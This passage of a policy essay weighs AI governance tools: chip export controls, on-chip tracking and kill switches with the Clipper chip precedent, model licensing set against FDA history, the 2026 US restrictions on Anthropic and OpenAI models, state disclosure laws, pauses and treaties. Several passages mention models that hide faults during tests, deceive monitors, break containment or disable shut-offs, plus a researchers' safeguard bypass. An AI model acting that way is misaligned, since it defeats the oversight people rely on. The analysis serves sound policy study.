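It is unclear how much of this growth the controls caused. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed the sale. But the controls did remove Chinese companies' main reason to prefer foreign chips, which was that they were better. Share of sales is also a poor measure of quality. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the developer DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

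The controls may therefore delay Chinese AI now and weaken American influence over it later. Once China can make enough good chips, neither export limits nor mechanisms inside American chips will affect its largest projects. A year's delay is most useful if developers use it to solve alignment, or if governments use it to negotiate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Amodei also welcomes the steps the White House has taken to set up a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents. These steps suggest that the controls have not ruled out all cooperation.

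### The Clipper chip

The American government had tried once before to put a control mechanism inside privately owned chips. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government wanted people to have strong encryption but feared it would make wiretaps useless.

Each chip had its own permanent key. Two government agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a branch of the Treasury, each kept half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's temporary key, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal permission could collect both halves, recover the temporary key and listen. The receiving chip checked the block and would not work without a valid one, so that nobody could use the encryption while keeping the police out.

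In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to get around the check. It was only 16 bits long, so one in 65,536 random blocks would pass. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment, and then make an encrypted call that the police could not unlock. The agency's engineers were among the world's best, but they had kept much of the design secret, so outsiders had little chance to find the flaw before the government adopted the design.

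Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, and officials gave up on it within about three years. Criminals could use other encryption instead, and foreign customers had reason to avoid any product that American agencies could unlock. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, but in 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The United States relaxed most of the export limits the next year. Some of the damage lasted, though, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the deliberately weak keys that exporters had once had to support.

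Clipper is a close precedent for the security and trust problems of on-chip controls, but a worse guide to how fast buyers will switch. A competent programmer could write good encryption software in the 1990s, while making a competitive AI chip requires factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and machines that China cannot buy. Buyers who distrust an American AI chip therefore have fewer alternatives than people who distrusted Clipper did, though their governments have more reason to pay for new ones.

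### Location checks and remote shut-off in Nvidia's chips

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported AI chips are. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' demands but published no evidence of a backdoor. Within a week Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's chips had no kill switches and should never have them, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. Within weeks Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy the H20, and the location checks had become an argument for Chinese chips while they were still only a proposal.

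Nvidia has since accepted part of what Congress wanted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia staff told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them. Foster said the staff put nothing in writing. The bill would accept signals from the chip, inspections or a company's own statements, so a company could comply with quite weak checks.

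On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public testimony, Nvidia announced tighter safeguards, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) explains that foreign companies specialising in renting out AI chips must now use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies where the chips are so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The requirement may reduce smuggling, but because it exempts American cloud companies, it also gives foreign customers a reason to prefer them.

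Abuse of a location check reveals where a company keeps its chips, while abuse of a remote shut-off can disable hospitals, banks and armies that depend on those chips. A president or executive with sole control of the shut-off could turn off everyone else's AI and leave his own running, which would make it a powerful tool for an AI-enabled coup.

The shut-off also has the larger possible benefit, because shutting off the chips might be the fastest way to stop a misaligned system that was spreading across many data centres. But leading models are already good at hacking, and a system that could escape human control might also be able to disable the shut-off or use it against the people trying to stop the system. Location checks seem worth having sooner, because they help enforce existing export rules and do less damage if they fail.

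### Guardrails for compute policy

Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls can harm privacy and concentrate power, and they propose limits on the controls. The table combines their proposals with later ones.

| Guardrail | Side effect it reduces | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small-scale AI work and ordinary computing | Compliance costs and surveillance of people who pose little danger | Dangerous models that need less compute each year |
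| Review thresholds regularly | Controls that cover the wrong companies | Lobbying over each review |
| Verify training without revealing its contents | Surveillance and theft of trade secrets | Training on chips that nobody has registered |
| Divide control of a shut-off among several parties | Political abuse and stolen keys | Faults in the chip's design |
| Provide public compute | Dependence on a few cloud and AI companies | Favouritism in deciding who may use it |

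Narrowing the scope of the controls is the least risky of these options. A government can exempt gaming chips and modest research projects at little risk, because frontier training needs far more chips. But as training becomes more efficient, the exemption will either cover more dangerous models or have to shrink.

Privacy-preserving verification can reduce the conflict between catching cheats and protecting users. Yonadav Shavit described a scheme in 2023 in which chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer later gives an inspector an account of the whole training run, and the inspector repeats small parts of the run on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match the fingerprints, the account is very likely true. The inspector can learn how much compute the run used without taking away the model or the data. This comes close to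 a risk-superior move, but nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale of a frontier data centre.

Dividing control among several key holders is most useful for remote shut-offs. Sastry and colleagues compare this arrangement to the locks on nuclear weapons, which stop one person from acting alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each key holder has a 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 5% chance of being unable to act in an emergency.

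| Keys needed | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that the shut-off fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring two keys out of three lowers the risks of both theft and failure, whereas requiring two out of two makes theft harder but failure more likely. This assumes that the key holders are independent, but the two agencies that held Clipper's keys both answered to the president. For AI chips, one key could belong to a court and another to an allied government. Blaze's attack on Clipper needed no keys, so even perfect key holders would not have prevented it. Outside experts therefore also have to be able to examine the design before anyone installs it.

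Public compute means chips that a government pays for and lends to universities, small companies and independent safety researchers. The United States began a pilot programme in 2024, and SB 53 provides for a public cluster in California. Such a cluster could let independent researchers test models and repeat experiments without asking a large company for access, though it would not make a start-up equal to Anthropic, whose compute bill is almost $40 billion a year. A separate body should allocate the chips, because officials who also set the thresholds can use both powers to punish critics.

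These guardrails do little about foreign substitution, because a Chinese buyer has little reason to trust an American promise of narrow scope or an American judge who holds a key. A shared design that Chinese engineers could inspect, with keys held in several countries, might be more acceptable to Beijing, but it would need an agreement between the two governments. While the export controls last, China has reason to suspect that the real purpose is to keep it behind. Without such an agreement, a government that restricts chip exports relies on a lead that the restrictions help to shorten, and other countries may use any pause in training to stockpile compute.

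## Licences and pre-release approval

Instead of regulating chips, a government can license finished models so that officials can catch faults the developers missed. But officials may keep useful models from the public, large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, and politicians may grant approval in exchange for favours.

### Two kinds of error

The developer gives the regulator its own test results and access to the model. Government staff or outside experts then measure dangerous abilities, try to defeat the safeguards and look for signs that the model deceives its overseers. Officials can approve the model, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a short list of permitted customers. The outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. A model with a well-hidden fault goes on sale if officials must show that it is dangerous. If the company must show that its model is safe,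 doubt alone can keep it off the market, and nobody can yet prove that a very capable model is aligned.

The regulator can approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Suppose companies submit 100 models, of which two are dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The table compares a fault that the test usually finds with one that the model hides when it detects the test.

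| | Ordinary fault | Fault hidden during tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test flags a dangerous model | 80% | 10% |
| Dangerous models held back, out of 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Safe models held back, out of 98 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Safe models held back for each dangerous one | 6 | 49 |

If the fault is an ordinary one, refusing every flagged model makes sense when releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If the fault is hidden, the flagged models are no more likely to be dangerous than the other 90, so a regulator should either refuse all the models or drop the test, depending on whether it thinks the danger is great enough to justify refusal.

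### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Drug regulators have risked both errors for decades. Thalidomide, a West German sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in 1957 and injured more than 10,000 children before birth. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. The law then gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to object, after which a company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept returning the application as incomplete, mainly because she suspected that the drug damaged adults' nerves. She was still asking for evidence when the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. The delay protected Americans from a harm she had not been looking for, although samples the company had already given to doctors injured at least 17 American children.

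In 1962 Congress amended drug law to require companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that about 42 new substances a year had reached the American market between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. His model of the market predicted no such fall, so he attributed all of it to the amendments. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

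Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where regulation was looser. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments only halved it.

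The physician William Wardell called the American delay a "drug lag". One of his examples was practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, which he estimated could save 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 its maker largely withdrew it because it had severely damaged some patients' eyes. The delay therefore denied heart patients a useful drug but also spared others an injury that British regulators had not foreseen.

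Later research suggests that the FDA could work faster and still do more good than harm. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and it began working to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had given patients 140,000 to 310,000 more years of life. Even attributing to the change all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, they put the loss at about 56,000 years. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely as others to leave the market later for safety reasons, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. Hiring more reviewers looks like a risk-superior move, but setting deadlines that force decisions before reviewers are ready does not.

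Officials have reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while patients who die waiting seldom know what would have saved them. In 1974 the FDA's head, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find one case in which Congress had investigated a failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings about approvals were too numerous to count. AIDS patients were an exception, because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. They protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 and helped to win faster access.

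### Where the comparison with drugs fails

An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so its test results may predict its later behaviour less reliably than a drug trial predicts a drug's later effects. An AI model can also do damage before any licence for release applies to it, whereas a drug stored in a warehouse harms nobody.

Delaying an AI model also does different harm from delaying a drug. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time, while a drug may stay useful for decades. But a patient waiting for a drug may have no substitute, whereas most AI users can keep using an earlier model.

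With AI, a wrong refusal may be more visible than a wrong approval, the reverse of the pattern with drugs. A company that has to switch off a model with millions of users will publicise it widely, whereas a misaligned model may do nothing suspicious for months. AI regulators could therefore come under more pressure to approve than the FDA does. However, a company can withdraw a closed model within hours, so a wrong approval is easier to correct than it is with a drug, unless the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

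### Capture by companies, leverage by politicians

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to make the rules serve the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Even without bribery, officials who need to understand frontier models may come to see the problem as a few companies do, because they rely on those companies for data, access and trained staff.

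Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues governments take up, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews record opinions and cannot show how much any law changed as a result, but they do show that these experts mainly feared weak rules or none. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, makes nearly the opposite charge, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

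OpenAI's conduct in 2023 gives some support to both views. In May, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category of the AI Act. A company can favour a licence that its competitors would struggle to get and still resist rules that would constrain its own products.

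Political leverage means that an official uses control over a permit to get something from a company that is unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May 2026 that a government standing between AI companies and their revenue could extract concessions, including over speech. Richard Nixon saw the same possibility in broadcasting. In September 1972, the White House's secret tapes recorded him saying that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble because it owned television stations and needed to renew their licences. Within months, groups that included Nixon's allies challenged the licences of the paper's two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both after a legal fight of more than two years.

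Protecting a licensing agency from capture by the companies it regulates can make it easier for politicians to use licences as leverage, and vice versa. An agency that answers directly to the president may resist the companies better, but the president can also misuse it more easily. Independent experts and conflict-of-interest rules help against capture, while narrow criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal help against political leverage.

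### The American interventions of 2026

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic before it had any procedure for reviewing models. Kahn recounts that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

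On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence. One article in Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. Another pointed out that the order sets up the method of measuring models that a mandatory scheme would need.

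Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to order Anthropic not to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security organisations the same day. It could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

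Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that older models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

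On this evidence, the government held back a model that was little more dangerous than those already on sale. It published no technical case for doing so. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. This still inconveniences users, and the benefit is small if weaker models can do the same work.

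On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said that the government had asked for the limited release, and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

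Conner concludes in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that all this amounts to a licensing system in practice. He argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that although no single step created a licence, every developer knew after 12 June what could follow if it refused a request. The Center leans towards the Democrats, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's release. They are right that the arrangement has the effect of a licensing system, but it lacks everything that makes a licensing law tolerable, such as known criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called it "almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts in time.

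The government's motive is harder to establish. Punishment is plausible, because the government had quarrelled with Anthropic earlier and gave it an order while OpenAI received a request. But the government lifted the order within three weeks and also restricted a company with which it had no such quarrel. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It worries more about how the same powers could be used. For example, a government could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

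In August the companies agreed to the review framework that the June order had called for, though its test criteria remain secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of firms took part. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. That spares their developers a review, but some developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

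Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Deadlines followed only in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will form a safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

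An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make such audits useful. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, and the auditors knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI auditors have no instrument as reliable as a pollution meter, but those picked by the company they audit face the same temptation to report falsely.

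### Which danger each measure addresses

Supporters and critics often call all these interventions AI safety policy, yet few of them were aimed at misalignment.

| Measure | What prompted it or what it examines | Value against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's supply chain designation | A dispute over contract terms | None |
| June executive order | Hacking ability | Indirect, since a system escaping control would probably need to hack |
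| Export controls of 12 June | A way for users to get past safeguards | Little |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Mainly hacking ability | Some extra time for testing |
| September accord | "Model safety" in general | Depends on what the auditors examine |

A model can pass every misuse test and still be misaligned, because those tests measure what users can make it do. The August framework's restrictions on access during the government's review matter more. Nolan reports that the model stays in a high-security environment and the company's own employees have limited access to it. This would restrict internal use, which release licences normally don't cover, but only for up to 30 days and only after the company has chosen to submit the model.

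### Three state laws that require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish information rather than seek approval before releasing a model. The main duties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers, which California and New York define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
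|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and protect whistleblowers | Register with the state and publish a safety framework | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Set by the act |
| Can officials refuse a release in advance? | No | No | No |

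The state laws deal with loss of control more directly than the federal measures do. Under SB 53, the catastrophic risks that a developer's framework must address include a model evading its developer's control. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to defeat monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, so the law also covers models that nobody has yet applied to release. Illinois also requires audits of whether companies do what they publish. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

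Officials who cannot withhold permission have little to offer in exchange for favours. An attorney general can still choose whom to sue, but must then persuade a court.

The states give up the power to stop a dangerous release. A company can publish a weak framework and follow it without breaking the law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing. Fines are also small for the largest firms. New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, which is what Anthropic spent on computing about every 13 minutes in the summer of 2026. Narrow definitions also exempt some incidents from reporting. California, for example, did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable.

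Congress could add a narrow emergency power to rules like these. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. If such a restriction had lapsed after ten days unless a judge extended it, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its evidence against Fable by 22 June, eight days before it lifted the controls. But a judge could not detect misalignment that the tests had missed, and the power would not apply to developers in other countries.

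## Pauses, treaties and threats of sabotage

A pause can stop all frontier development at once, whereas a licensing agency judges one model at a time. A treaty can extend the pause to developers abroad, over whom the agency has no power. The side effects depend mainly on which developers stop, which continue, and what happens to AI chips during the pause.

### Pauses by a firm, a country and a treaty

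Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares three kinds of pause. A company in the lead can pause to test its newest system until a competitor catches up. This needs no new authority and ends on its own, but leads now last only a few months. A government can stop every company on its territory for longer, but if it exempts national security, the work may move to the military, where the public sees less of it. A treaty could close that loophole. If it left nowhere for development to continue, however, the pause might become permanent, and the enforcement system could grow into a worldwide apparatus of control.

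In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how long others would take to catch up if leading countries paused AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. If the United States paused alone, they expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

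| | One company | One country | Treaty among most states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until someone else reaches the frontier | A few months | About six months for the United States | Possibly decades, if enforcement works |
| Rivals | Catch up, and may hire its staff | Foreign developers catch up | Non-members and cheats continue in secret |
| Research | The company can study its newest model | Work on new capabilities moves abroad or to the military | Members can restrict it, if they agree on what to forbid |
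| Hardware | Competitors can rent the chips it leaves idle | Chips go to permitted uses or foreign customers | Inspectors can track chips and limit their use |

### Displacement and Anthropic's pause commitment

Displacement occurs when a pause shifts work to other developers, who may be less careful. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its 2023 promise to pause training and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, warns that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful companies would also lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help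 from regulators.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a pause by one developer raises the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose the first developer to build superintelligence determines the outcome. A careful developer would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one would have a 20% chance. If the careful developer is 60% likely to be first, the total risk is 11%. Pausing cuts the careful developer's risk to 3% but lets the careless one catch up. If the careful developer's chance of being first falls to 30%, the total risk rises to 14.9%. If its lead is long enough to keep that chance at 60%, the total risk falls to 9.8%. The pause reduces the total risk as long as the careful developer's chance of being first stays above about 53%.

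Anthropic's new policy follows the same logic. The company still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, but companies keep their newest models secret.

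Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could have forced it to stop. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Because a pause would have hurt the company, it would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have moved governments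 to act.

The displacement argument is sound for a company with a small lead and reckless competitors. It is also convenient, because every company can believe it is the careful one. If they all reason this way, none of them will pause.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A pause that stops training but not chip production creates a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that developers can use all at once when the pause ends. If usable compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year pause allows the largest training run to grow sixteenfold. Better algorithms add to this increase. The table assumes that research makes training three times as efficient each year, near the low end of the published estimates.

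| What continues during a two-year pause | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Jump in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 16 times | 9 times | 144 times |
| Chip production only | 16 times | None | 16 times |
| Research only | None | 9 times | 9 times |
| Limited chip production, which doubles compute in two years | 2 times | None | 2 times |
| Neither | None | None | None |

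The sixteenfold figure is probably too high for a real pause. Companies buy many of their chips to train larger models, so a ban on larger models would reduce orders. But people would keep using existing models, and developers could later switch many of the chips that serve those users to training.

Governments can also prevent the jump without closing any factories. They can limit the first training run after the pause to the pre-pause size and let the limit rise fourfold a year, so that development resumes at its old pace, two years late. But the spare chips would still exist, and a developer that broke the limit could make the whole jump at once. A cap on chip production removes that temptation but leaves fewer chips for other uses, such as medicine and science.

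Little historical evidence supports fears of an overhang. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for other technologies that had surged ahead after an interruption and found no clear example. But few of the technologies he considered depended on an input that kept accumulating during the interruption, as chips would during an AI pause.

### Belrose's case against a pause

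Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, combined several of these objections in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Her main argument was that alignment researchers learn by trying methods on real models and seeing what fails. She thought that the theoretical work of earlier years, when no capable models existed, had achieved little, and that a pause would put researchers back in that position. The overhang would then produce a sudden leap in capability, leaving them less time to correct mistakes. She also doubted that a realistic pause would cover every country, so she expected development to move abroad or underground.

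Belrose was optimistic about alignment itself, partly because developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Scher and colleagues consider the weights effectively opaque, since nobody can predict from billions of numbers what a model will do in a new situation. Access to the weights makes experiments much easier, but it has not stopped models from cheating or hiding their reasoning.

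Her argument about feedback was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Today's models already show many of the faults that alignment researchers want to study, and researchers could experiment on those models for years during a pause. Some faults may appear only in more capable systems, so her point still counts against a very long pause. Chip limits address the objection about a sudden leap. Displacement remains a serious problem for any one-country pause, and a treaty solves this problem only if its members can find and stop people who ignore the treaty.

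### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people now alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability x of causing immediate extinction, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

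Bostrom first compares building superintelligence at once with never building it, then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more expected life than people lose to ordinary deaths in that year. If the death rate is m before superintelligence and n after it, and the risk falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m − n) / (m + r).

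The answers vary enormously, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show. The discount rate is how much less people value a year of life for each year they have to wait for it.

| Risk at the start, and how fast it falls | Best delay without discounting | With a 3% discount rate | With the discount, if life afterwards is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% a year | None | None | None |
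| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | None | 29 years | None |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80%, falling by 0.1% a year | None | 612 years | 122 years |

One assumption in Bostrom's model makes waiting look more harmful than it is. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, so that they live 40 more years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of Bostrom's eight months. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best delay would be somewhat shorter, but still far longer than eight months.

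Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations. Anyone who counts them will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a delay only postpones the benefits. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* criticises the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its narrow standpoint all things considered, but thinks it deserves some weight.

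He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers will learn most once they can test the real system. This works only if the system is safe to keep and test, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were not. If a laboratory can't contain its newest model, a pause that starts after training is too late.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later admit other countries. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's reporting threshold, and DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many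 operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

Members would have to put any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their full speed, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so a few hidden chips could do little on their own. A monitored facility with 100,000 chips could pass the upper threshold in about seven hours. Inspectors would therefore need to be present all the time, at least until engineers developed reliable monitoring inside the chips.

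Better algorithms would weaken these limits, so the treaty also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or helps people evade inspection. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and other means to look for violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but does not say exactly which research governments should forbid. The side effects would depend largely on that choice, since a broad ban could stop useful alignment work and put thousands of scientists under surveillance, while a narrow one would leave loopholes.

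Under the treaty, members would first impose export controls, sanctions and visa bans on states that refuse to comply. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack a project heading for superintelligence, whether or not the state behind it had signed. Members would agree not to retaliate, but a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and could open some paths to authoritarian rule. They think the present course is more likely to lead to such rule. A halt would also slow mass unemployment, the spread of tools for cyberattacks and the arrival of AI that could make a first strike tempting. Governments that doubt the danger of misalignment might still sign for these benefits.

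*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar system under an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would report their use directly to the agency, which could lower the limits as algorithms improved. Member countries would get technical help, while export controls would keep advanced hardware from non-members.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to stop it, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone or could lose control of it. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold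 War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and hidden sabotage of training runs. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

Such deterrence works only if each side knows what the other is building, and large data centres look much the same from outside whatever they are computing.

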